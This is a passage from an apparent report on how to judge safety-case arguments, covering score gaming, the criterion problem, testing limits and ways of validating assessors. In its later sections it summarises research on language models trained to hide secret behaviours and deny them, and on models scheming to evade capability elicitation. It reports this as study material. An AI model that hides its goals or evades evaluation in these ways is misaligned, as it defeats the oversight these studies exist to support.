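How a developer can inflate the score depends on the scoring rule. If the rule is an average, the developer can add easy subclaims. Seven new ones rated 0.99 would raise the shuttle's average from 0.82 to 0.94 without any more wet-road tests. If the rule is a product or a sum of doubts, the developer can improve the score by leaving subclaims out. If the rule is a floor that every subclaim must meet, the developer can split a weak subclaim. Suppose the floor is 0.90 and the hazard list is rated 0.85. The developer can present one list for junctions and another for the rest of the route. If the two are independent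 and equally good, each is rated about 0.92 and both pass, although the chance that both are complete is still 0.85.

Checklists have a related weakness, even when nobody is dishonest. Nair and colleagues' technique includes four questions about whether to trust a hazard log. The questions are whether a different person verified it, whether the responsible manager is identified, whether attendance records exist for the hazard workshops, and whether information exists about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who have a long history of incompetence but work independently and attended every workshop. All four answers could still be "absolutely", because a record of incompetence is information about competence. The technique would then give very high confidence in the log.

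Graydon and Holloway recount that in the 1970s a British government committee on workplace safety found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. Britain introduced safety cases partly so that companies would have to work out the risks of their own operations. A published formula for scoring safety cases could encourage people to comply without thinking again.

A regulator can easily block some of these tricks by fixing the list of subclaims for a given type of system, having its own assessor do the ratings, and weighting hazards by risk instead of counting them. But it cannot stop developers from putting their effort into whatever the rule measures, so a rule that worked well on cases written before its publication may work less well on later ones.

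Developers can also influence an assessor's impressions. A developer who knows the assessor can write in the style the assessor likes and put the best evidence where a tired reader will see it. This takes more skill than adding seven easy subclaims, but is much harder to detect. If the rule is published, the regulator can at least compare cases that arrived before and after publication to see whether developers have begun to divide their hazards differently.

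## The criterion problem in judging safety arguments

To find out whether a scoring rule is more accurate than an assessor, a regulator has to check the verdicts of both against some standard of correctness. Burgess used parole violations for this. Safety assessment has no agreed standard, partly because accidents are rare and partly because a verdict on an argument can be right in more than one sense.

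### The problem in personnel psychology

Psychologists who select people for jobs have faced a similar difficulty, which they call the criterion problem, for about a century. They validate a hiring test by comparing people's scores with their later job performance, so they need a way to measure that performance. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, trace the debate from 1917 and report that nearly all the field's pioneers took part. They also describe calls for psychologists to validate the criteria as well as the tests.

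American aircrew selection in the Second World War illustrates the criterion problem. About 61% of air cadets had failed flight training between 1926 and 1935, according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), so the armed forces recruited psychologists to write better selection tests. Thorndike's *Problems and Techniques* (1947) gives the aim as making both training and combat operations as effective as possible. Finishing training is much easier to record than fighting well, but a man can do one without the other. The National Research Council credits Captain John Jenkins's 1950 report on these tests with exposing the dangers of inadequate performance measures.

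Thorndike later used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything that makes someone good at a job. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* quotes Thorndike's 1949 remark that it is "very complex and never completely accessible". Employers have to use whatever they can measure, which is called the actual criterion. An actual criterion is deficient if it misses part of the ultimate one, as typing speed misses an administrative assistant's skill with clients. It is contaminated if it also measures something irrelevant, such as how much the boss likes the assistant.

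Contamination can make a useless test look valid. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly. The score and the rating will agree even if the test measures nothing of value. Grove and Meehl doubted the outcome ratings in the electroshock study for the same kind of reason.

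Random error in a criterion does less harm than deficiency or systematic contamination, which a larger sample doesn't correct. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that with enough cases, researchers using a noisy criterion will choose the same tests as they would with a precise one, provided both measure the same kind of performance. She also explains that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgment about what the organisation values, because psychologists can check a test against a criterion but generally have nothing against which to check the criterion itself.

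Most organisations have chosen convenient criteria, such as training grades or supervisors' ratings. The psychologist Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that his colleagues concentrated on criteria that were "predictable rather than appropriate". Many of the studies in which rules outperformed experts used flawed criteria of this kind, but every study had some criterion for scoring the predictions.

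### Three meanings of a right verdict

Suppose the assessor accepts the shuttle's safety case. This verdict could be right or wrong in three senses:

- The shuttle is as safe as its top claim says.
- The argument and evidence justify believing the top claim.
- Accepting the shuttle was the best decision, given what the assessor knew and what would have happened otherwise.

Three invented histories show how these come apart.

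| What happened | Was the shuttle as safe as claimed? | Did the argument justify the claim? | Was acceptance the right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer copied the hazard list from a tram and tested only on dry roads. The shuttle never hurts anyone. | Yes | No | No |
| The argument was thorough, but a supplier had secretly changed the brake material and falsified its certificates. | No | Yes | Yes |
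| The developer claimed one injury per million kilometres but showed only that there would be about two. The minibus it replaced caused five. | No | No | Yes |

The last case has real counterparts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that human surgeons make a fair number of mistakes, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk to patients. A regulator might reasonably accept such a robot even though nobody could show that it was extremely reliable. In a short follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they argue that regulators should openly treat such a choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, instead of stretching the technical evidence to cover it.

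Scoring verdicts by whether the system was safe comes closest to what Burgess did. But safety is a rate of harm, and one system's record is weak evidence of its rate. A shuttle that causes an average of one injury per million kilometres has a 39% chance of hurting at least one person in its first 500,000 kilometres, while a shuttle that is twice as dangerous has a 37% chance of hurting nobody over the same distance. Judging the two by their records would often rank them in the wrong order.

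An accident record can also be deficient, because it misses hazards that have not yet caused harm, such as a fault that appears only in heavy snow. It can be contaminated by the skill of a safety driver who brakes before the shuttle has to. If the record includes minor incidents, it also depends on how honestly the operator reports them.

Commercial aviation shows that software can have a good record without a good argument for its safety. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explain why meeting them is enough. He reported that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to software that failed to meet its requirements. That record is impressive, but it leaves out incidents that investigators traced to faulty requirements,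 which the guidelines do not cover. It may be an appropriate measure of whether the guidelines work, but it is a deficient measure of whether the software makes aircraft safe, because passengers are in the same danger whether a programmer misread the requirements or someone wrote the wrong ones.

The criterion closest to what an assessor has to decide is whether the argument justified the claim, and it can be applied without waiting for an accident. But applying it depends entirely on other people's judgment, and those people may share the assessor's blind spots. Investigators who reread a safety case after a crash also know which subclaim was false, so they may find the argument for it weaker than they would have beforehand.

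Whether accepting the shuttle was the right decision depends on values as well as facts. Two regulators who agreed on every fact could still disagree if they gave different weights to a serious injury, many minor ones, and the benefit of a bus service. Psychologists would call a bad choice of these weights criterion distortion.

The choice of criterion can decide which rule looks better. For instance, the Bayesian network that gave 86% confidence despite a distrusted hazard list might assess arguments badly but predict accidents well. Researchers would have to choose the criterion before they saw the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that favoured their own method.

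### How many systems a comparison would need

Suppose researchers want to know whether a rule approves fewer bad systems than assessors do, and they choose the simplest criterion, whether an approved system later has a serious failure. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 2% for systems the assessors approve and 1% for those the rule approves. Halving the failure rate would be a major improvement.

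The researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of systems in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The study would need about 4,600 approved systems, which would take 230 years for a regulator that approved 20 a year. The same formula gives these figures for other rates:

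| Failure rates | Systems in each group | Expected failures in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The last column hardly changes. Researchers need about 60 to 70 systems to fail before they can confirm that one method lets through half as many bad systems as another. Parole researchers had far less trouble because failures were common. Of the men cleared by the two prison psychiatrists, 15% later failed in one psychiatrist's group and 20% in the other's. Telling those rates apart takes about 900 men in each group, and the parole table at one Illinois prison drew on 2,772 cases.

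The researchers could save some effort by having the rule and the assessors judge the same systems, as most of the psychologists did. Systems that both approve can't show which of them judges better, so only the disagreements matter to the comparison. But in every disagreement, either the rule or the assessors would keep the system out of service.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Researchers can use tests instead of waiting for accidents to check modest claims about a system's safety, but not the strictest ones. Civil aircraft commonly have to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

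They ask what someone should believe about a program that has run for a test period t₀ without failing. They assume that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the person starts with no opinion about what the rate is. The probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, the tester would have to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

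A tester who already had good reasons to trust the program would need less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must already believe the median is roughly that high before testing begins. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief. In a safety case, that belief rests on arguments about the system's design and development, so the tests cannot provide an independent check on whether those arguments were good.

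Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different route. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission and calculated how long a tester would have to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
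| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still leave the estimate of the failure rate very uncertain, and developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of systems this expensive.

Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from the debugging record. The failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, and a curve fitted to the early faults can predict the rate after later ones are removed. For one experimental program, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the faults that remain longest are those that cause failures least often.

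Faster testing can help when a system receives inputs only rarely. If a program has to respond once a month and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing saves little time. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the simulator resembled the real world and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. Requirements had also become stricter, from a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant to 10⁻⁹ for that of a newer British reactor design.

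Littlewood and Strigini complain that others say they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 10⁻⁴. They claimed only that each kind of evidence has limits that depend on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. The shuttle's safety claim is much easier to test than an aircraft's. If the shuttle's true injury rate were one per million kilometres, it would have only a 5% chance of covering three million kilometres without an injury. Sixty identical shuttles, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, could cover that distance in one year. But by then they would already be carrying passengers, and the result would apply only if nobody had changed the software or the routes.

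### How review distorts the record

Even when outcomes exist, the review process determines which ones researchers see. Suppose an assessor and a rule each produce a verdict on the same 100 safety cases, and the assessor's verdict determines what happens in each case.

| | Rule approves | Rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor approves** | 70 systems, outcomes known | 10 systems, outcomes known |
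| **Assessor rejects** | 10 systems, outcomes unknown | 10 systems, outcomes unknown |

Researchers can learn how the ten systems that only the assessor approved turned out. If nine of them run safely, the assessor appears to have beaten the rule by nine to one. But if most systems are safe, most of the ten that only the rule approved would probably have run safely too, and nobody can count those in the rule's favour because they were never run. So when most systems are safe, the disagreements whose outcomes can be observed favour whichever method makes the decisions.

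Acting on a good warning can also hide how accurate it was. Suppose that 20 of another 100 shuttles get a low rating for their tests. Ten of those 20 have a serious braking fault, compared with two of the 80 with high ratings, so the ratings are very good at identifying dangerous shuttles. The low ratings prompt more tests, and the developers find and repair nine of the ten faults. Afterwards, 5% of the low-rated shuttles and 2.5% of the high-rated ones are still faulty, so the ratings look almost useless.

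If the developers had repaired all ten, the only faulty shuttles left would have been two with high ratings. A statistician who fitted a rule to later accidents might then conclude that poor tests are a sign of safety. Dawes's results depend on getting the direction of each cue right, and here the direction estimated from the outcome data would be wrong. Researchers could avoid the error by recording what developers changed in response to each rating, but they would still not know what would have happened without the changes.

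Systems also change for other reasons after approval. A verdict on the first version of the shuttle's software is weak evidence about an accident caused by the seventh. Repairs don't always make a program safer, because a programmer who removes one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of debugging ignore this possibility, and that a bad repair could do unlimited harm in a critical system. They also knew of no way to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability after a move to a new one.

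Pooling the records of many systems would help only if the systems were similar, and engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity between software systems. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how closely, a system that lands an aircraft automatically resembles one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, as a building task. Even if the systems were perfectly similar, having only a few of them would still be a problem. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and someone began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

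People could collect some of the missing data. Littlewood and Strigini call the failure to document decades of experience with critical software a missed opportunity. For example, engineers sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, but nobody records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. Such records would show how much confidence this common kind of evidence deserves, though not whether whole safety cases were sound.

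### What missing feedback means for rules and assessors

Without outcomes, nobody can fit a rule's weights to past safety cases or check whether a rule with equal weights works. But assessors need outcomes too, to learn from their overall verdicts and to show that they have any skill. Recht quotes Meehl's answer to a clinician who claimed special insight, "we can check up on him actuarially", but nobody can check up on safety assessors this way because the outcomes are missing.

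Someone could argue from this that a unit-weight rule should be the default. Assessors get feedback on details, such as a mistaken calculation, so their ratings of individual subclaims may well be skilled. They get almost none on how they combine those ratings, which is the only step the rule would replace. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, equal weights predicted better than the judges in every task, without any fitting to outcomes. Consistency also matters under any criterion, because if an assessor approves a case in March and rejects an identical one in June, with nothing else changed, at least one verdict is wrong.

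The record of unit-weight rules comes from fields where outcomes existed, because researchers cannot test any method without them. That alone is no reason to think that adding up ratings stops working when nobody can check the results.

A better version of the reply is that Dawes did not use outcomes to set the weights when he added up test scores equally, but earlier researchers had already used outcomes to discard many bad cues. Gottfredson reports that by the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had run hundreds of studies comparing tests with later performance. The Army Air Forces revised their battery of aircrew tests nine times between 1942 and 1945 in response to research, and admissions tests had faced decades of checking against students' grades. Nobody has used outcomes to screen the subclaims in safety arguments or assessors' ratings of them.

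Logic makes up for some of the missing outcome data. We know without data that a complete hazard list can't make a shuttle more dangerous, whereas nobody could have known without data whether a particular answer on a personality questionnaire was a good sign. But the rule uses an assessor's rating of the list, not its actual completeness. If assessors give high ratings to arguments that look familiar, the ratings might have little to do with safety, and adding them up consistently would not help.

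Anyone who argues for using a rule by default also has to specify which rule. For the shuttle, the average of the ratings is 0.82, the weakest is 0.60 and the product is 0.51. With a threshold of 0.80, the shuttle passes under the average and fails under the other two. Each rule always gives the same result for the same ratings, and none requires outcome data. In hiring and admissions, researchers could compare such rules by checking which best predicted outcomes. Safety assessors lack the outcome data to do this, which weakens trust in their impressions but also removes the usual way to choose a rule to replace them.

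The lack of feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt that assessors combine ratings well, but it gives little reason to trust any particular formula. Although it offers the least support for equal weights when one failed subclaim should decide the verdict, it offers the most when the choice of rule matters least, such as when a regulator ranks similar shuttles with the same subclaims and no very low ratings.

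### Who has to prove what

Graydon and Holloway place the burden of proof on advocates of a technique for calculating confidence. Critics don't have to show that the technique fails if its advocates have no good evidence, such as a controlled experiment, that it works. Once someone has found a counterexample, the advocates have even more to prove.

This is a reasonable standard for anyone proposing a formula to a regulator. But applying it only to formulas exempts assessors' overall impressions, which have no controlled experiments behind them either. A regulator who relies on those impressions has also chosen a method, and long use does not validate a method if nobody has recorded its mistakes. Clinicians, for example, had been predicting patients' outcomes for generations before Meehl compared their predictions with those of formulas.

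The safety record of industries such as aviation is evidence in favour of current practice, but it reflects the whole system of design rules, redundant equipment, trained pilots and accident investigation. It cannot show how much the assessors' way of combining evidence contributed. Rushby adds that the record becomes less relevant as new kinds of system and new methods of assurance appear, which is one reason for using explicit safety arguments.

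In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that others were citing their work to argue that, since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators had been right to certify aircraft software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject this inference. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, regulators should limit their confidence rather than conclude that their existing method is adequate.

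A fairer standard would tie the burden of proof to what each side claims and to the harm an error would do. Advocates who claim only that a rule is more consistent can prove it now by giving assessors the same cases twice. Advocates who claim that a rule is more accurate need a criterion, as do assessors who claim that experience makes impressions more accurate. The burden should be heaviest on anyone who would use one method, whether a formula or an impression, to justify putting a system into service when another method had raised a specific doubt about it.

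Developers and regulators hold the safety cases and incident reports, so neither a researcher with a formula nor an individual assessor can meet the demand for accuracy on their own. Littlewood and Strigini blame commercial incentives for much of the secrecy. A regulator could reduce this secrecy by making approval conditional on keeping the assessor's original ratings, a log of later changes and a record of every serious failure, and sharing all three with researchers.

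## Substitutes for real outcomes

Even if regulators started collecting such records now, researchers could not compare rules with assessors for years, because too few approved systems would have failed. Until then, they can score verdicts on safety arguments against a substitute, such as flaws they have planted in the arguments or the verdict of an expert panel. All the available substitutes are deficient or contaminated, but some are good enough to settle part of the question.

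### Planted flaws

Researchers can damage a safety argument in a known way and count how many assessors notice. In the shuttle's case, they might remove one hazard from the list or replace the test results with another vehicle's. They would know the right answer immediately, and it wouldn't depend on what most experts believe. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, give source code inspection as an example of a task that can be studied this way.

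Experiments of this kind on safety arguments are scarce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, blame the general lack of evidence about safety cases on a shortage of public examples, controlled studies and funding. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on whether the choice of notation influenced an argument's structure, but did not test whether readers could find flaws. The most useful models for a planted-flaw test come from reviews of other technical material.

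*Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) describes an experiment that scored reviewers against a list of 48 known flaws. It measured recall, the share of the flaws that a reviewer found, and precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that were real flaws. Both measures are necessary, because a reviewer who objected to every line of a document would have perfect recall but low precision.

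Researchers who plant flaws in a document still don't know what flaws it already had. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker by inserting 90 mistakes into 15 copies of scientific papers. It calculated recall from the inserted mistakes alone, and estimated precision separately by having people verify what the checker had flagged in 60 published papers. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a worse problem, in a test where language models audited the records of other AI systems. The original answer key listed one violation in some records that contained two, so auditors were penalised for correct findings. On new tasks with two violations, the models reported exactly one in 62–100% of the tasks and both in at most 33%. For the trading tasks, the models were told that exactly one record was false, which may explain part of this. An assessor who expects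 one flaw might also stop after finding it.

Somebody also has to decide whether an assessor's comment refers to a planted flaw, and that person can be wrong. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a correction for such errors. Language models judged whether reviews of 47 software design documents had reported particular defects, and the researchers mixed in six sham defects per document. They then calculated

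adjusted recall = (p − f) / (s − f)

where p is the share of real defects that the judges credit to a review, s is the share they recognise in controls that are known to report a defect, and f is the share of sham defects they wrongly credit. With invented values of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.10, adjusted recall is 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63. The correction assumes that the judges make mistakes equally often on controls and on reviewers' own comments.

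AI researchers have planted problems in whole systems as well as in documents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and listed ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the most effective extra tool.

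These figures depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time if a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The figures also don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools turned up good evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. This bears on the use of rules because, in Meehl's terms, the agent failed at combining information rather than collecting it.

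The main weakness of planted flaws is that researchers can plant only what they can imagine, while the most dangerous gap in a safety case may be a hazard that nobody has thought of. Researchers can at least copy flaws that have occurred, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts into seven categories. Outsiders can also judge whether planted flaws look realistic, as three independent researchers did for the 14 defects in the experiment in *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020).

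### Approved cases that later failed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. About 40% of the hazards in it were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades.

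Researchers could collect accepted safety cases that later proved defective and test whether a rule would have rejected them. The flaws would be real, unlike planted ones, and at least some would have mattered. It seems a simple rule would have rejected the Nimrod safety case, since counting the unresolved hazards would have been enough.

But hindsight would distort the ratings, since anyone who rereads the Nimrod's safety case now will look hardest at the fuel system. Researchers who study only disasters also can't tell a useful rule from one that rejects every safety case. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues informally reviewed the safety cases for several important systems and report in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that they found flawed arguments in every one. If that is typical, finding flaws in the safety case of an aircraft that crashed is weak evidence that the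 flaws predicted the crash.

A better study would match each failed case with, say, four accepted cases for similar systems that have run for as long without a serious failure. The researchers would remove everything written after approval, disguise the systems and give the cases to assessors who didn't know which had failed. They could then count how often a method rated the failed case below a matched one, which chance alone would produce half the time. They would have to leave out the Nimrod, because most assessors would recognise it.

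This design reduces hindsight bias but not the effect of luck, since some matched systems may be just as dangerous. It also needs many files. Greenwell and colleagues found only eight public safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, which focused on papers from 2004 to 2024, found six arguments with recorded defeaters, including some by the researchers' own team. A regulator with access to confidential files could find many more.

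### Expert consensus

Researchers could have a panel of experts read a set of arguments and agree on a verdict for each, then use those verdicts as the criterion. This is quick and works for any argument, but the experts may have trouble agreeing. Two researchers on Greenwell's team independently looked for fallacies in a safety case for flying aircraft closer together vertically. One found 15 and the other 18, with only four in common. In all four, the evidence did not support the claim immediately above it. None of the 13 fallacies of other kinds appeared on both lists. The reviewers marked repetitions differently, which explains some of the disagreement, and they later agreed on a joint list of 29.

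External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case worked in a similar way. The company had argued that its AI models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims by deception. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two members of the review team each checked the logic of one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, among other faults. Such a list is good material for an experiment, but it records one team's objections, some of which may be wrong.

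The same caution applies to rating objections. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses reviewers' scores for 171 AI-generated defeaters from two industrial safety cases. The reviewers gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for what flaw it alleged, where the flaw was and why it mattered. They gave top marks to specific, reasonable statements, but such statements can still be mistaken.

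Consensus has a more basic limit as a criterion for comparing rules with experts, because no rule can beat a panel whose opinion defines the right answer. Suppose ten of 100 arguments are broken in a way that the panel overlooks. A rule that judged all 100 correctly would agree with the panel on only 90 and appear 90% accurate, while a rule that copied all the panel's judgments, including the ten mistakes, would score 100%. A rule could still agree with the panel more often than a single assessor does, because averaging several opinions removes some of the noise in each. That would be a reason to use the rule as a cheap replacement for a panel, but it wouldn't show that either was right.

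### Consistency

Researchers can avoid choosing a right answer by giving an assessor the same case twice and comparing the two assessments, as Cyra and Górski did with their students. But consistency alone is easy to achieve, since an assessor could give every safety case the same rating.

James Shanteau and David Weiss therefore proposed an index that also rewards telling cases apart. They named it the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, partly after the statistician William Cochran. If an assessor rates each case r times, the index is

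r × (variance between the cases' average ratings) / (average variance of repeated ratings of one case)

Suppose an assessor rates three shuttles twice and gives the first 0.20 and 0.30, the second 0.50 and 0.60, and the third 0.80 and 0.90. The averages are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85, which have a variance of 0.09. Each pair of ratings has a variance of 0.005, so the index is 2 × 0.09 / 0.005, or 36. If another assessor's ratings are 0.40 and 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65, and 0.50 and 0.70, the index is only 0.25, because the two ratings of each shuttle differ more than the averages for different shuttles do.

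A high index doesn't mean the ratings are right. An assessor who scored safety cases by page count would get the highest possible index, because the scores would differ between cases and each case would get the same score every time. Shanteau and Weiss accept that telling cases apart consistently is necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

The index can also favor rules for a trivial reason. Any rule is perfectly consistent when it receives the same ratings twice, so its index is infinite as long as the totals differ between cases. For a fairer comparison, an assessor would read each file twice, some weeks apart, and rate the subclaims afresh each time. The researchers would apply the rule to both sets of ratings and compare the results with the assessor's two overall verdicts. This would show how much inconsistency remains when the ratings vary. The files would need new names and a new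 layout so that the assessor didn't just remember the earlier answers.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers can instead test the experts on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, weights each expert's opinion by their performance on such a test. Before giving an opinion on the real question, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty calibration questions about quantities in their field. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

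These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true figures should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures the departure from these shares with

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the expected share in a range and sᵢ is the actual share. With n questions, 2nI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability of a departure at least this large arising by chance.

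Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and the true figures fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times in the four ranges, instead of the ideal 1, 9, 9 and 1. Eight of the 20 lie outside the expert's 90% ranges. I is 0.31, 2nI is 12.4, and the calibration score is about 0.006. An expert with the ideal pattern would score 1.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are, meaning how narrowly they concentrate on part of the plausible range. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off.

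Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies carried out since 2006. They weighted the experts using most of the calibration questions in each study and scored the combined answers on the rest. The weighted combination beat an equal average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplied calibration by informativeness. The equal average was better calibrated, but the weighted combination scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower. In an earlier test that left out one question at a time, Robert Clemen had found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure was biased against his method. Critics also doubt whether skill on the calibration questions carries over to the question of interest, which has no known answer.

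For the shuttle, a calibration question might be how many hazards the operators of an earlier shuttle added to its list in the first year. If an assessor answered such questions well, that would be a reason to trust their 0.90 for the hazard list more than a colleague's 0.70. The questions would barely test how well the assessor combines three ratings into a verdict, so they would help a regulator choose assessors but not decide whether to use a rule.

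### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tested their version of the Delphi method, in which language models replaced the experts, against known answers. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as technology futurist or macroeconomist. The copies estimated the probability of an event over up to five rounds, stopping once the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds, whereas Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy.

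The validation used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and with answers known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the human forecasts were sometimes over six months more recent. The panel's estimates tended to vary more on questions it got wrong, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

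Barrett and colleagues cautiously concluded that the panel could estimate the probability of defeaters in their cyber-misuse argument. This step is much weaker than the validation. A Metaculus question has a closing date and a way to settle the answer. The defeater "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, so nobody could ever check the panel's estimate of 71%. A newer model might forecast much better, but nobody could check its estimate of this defeater either.

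The repeated estimates also give reason for doubt. Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times on each of eight defeaters. Seven received average probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme and so evade attempts to elicit their abilities by further training, received 19%. The published averages and standard deviations imply a Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index of about 110, which looks excellent, but the index falls to about 4 without the eighth defeater. The other seven averages have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, less than the typical variation of 5.4 points between runs on the same defeater. Readers can therefore learn very little from a single run about which of those seven defeaters is most serious.

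Researchers could still test the panel properly by rewriting defeaters as questions with dates and conditions, such as whether a specified monitoring system will miss an attack in the next year. They could then score the panel once the answers are known.

### Incidents and refuted subclaims

These questions concern outcomes that can be observed well before an accident. In the shuttle's first year, its operator may discover a hazard missing from the list, or find that the brakes perform worse on wet leaves than expected from the tests. Either discovery would refute a subclaim without anyone being hurt.

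Herd and Heinemann show how a developer could collect this evidence automatically. They attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, to individual claims. In their simulated example, a monitor calculates the share of nearby traffic cones that a detection program misses in each frame. If the share exceeds the threshold, the frame counts as evidence against the claim that the program detects cones well enough. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but on a real road someone would need another way to find the cones that the program had missed.

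Their method then updates confidence in the claim, raising it gradually while there are no violations and lowering it at once when one occurs. This deliberate departure from ordinary Bayesian updating makes sense for a warning system. Researchers who want to score assessors' earlier verdicts should use the recorded violations rather than the updated confidence, because the updates are designed to react strongly to bad news.

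Researchers can use refuted subclaims to test how people combine ratings, as well as the ratings themselves. Before approval, an assessor could state the probability that all three of the shuttle's subclaims will survive two years of operation. The product rule would give 0.51, while the assessor, judging by impression, might say 0.80. Researchers could collect both probabilities for many systems and calculate a Brier score for each method. They would need far fewer systems than a study of serious failures would, because refuted subclaims are likely to be much more common.

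This criterion is deficient because a subclaim can be false without making the system dangerous, and because rare hazards may not appear in two years. It is also contaminated by how hard the operator looks for problems. A careful operator who logs every near miss will refute more subclaims than a careless one, so their system will seem to have had the worse safety case. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same monitoring for every system and fixing in advance what counts as a refutation.

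### A trial of rules against impressions

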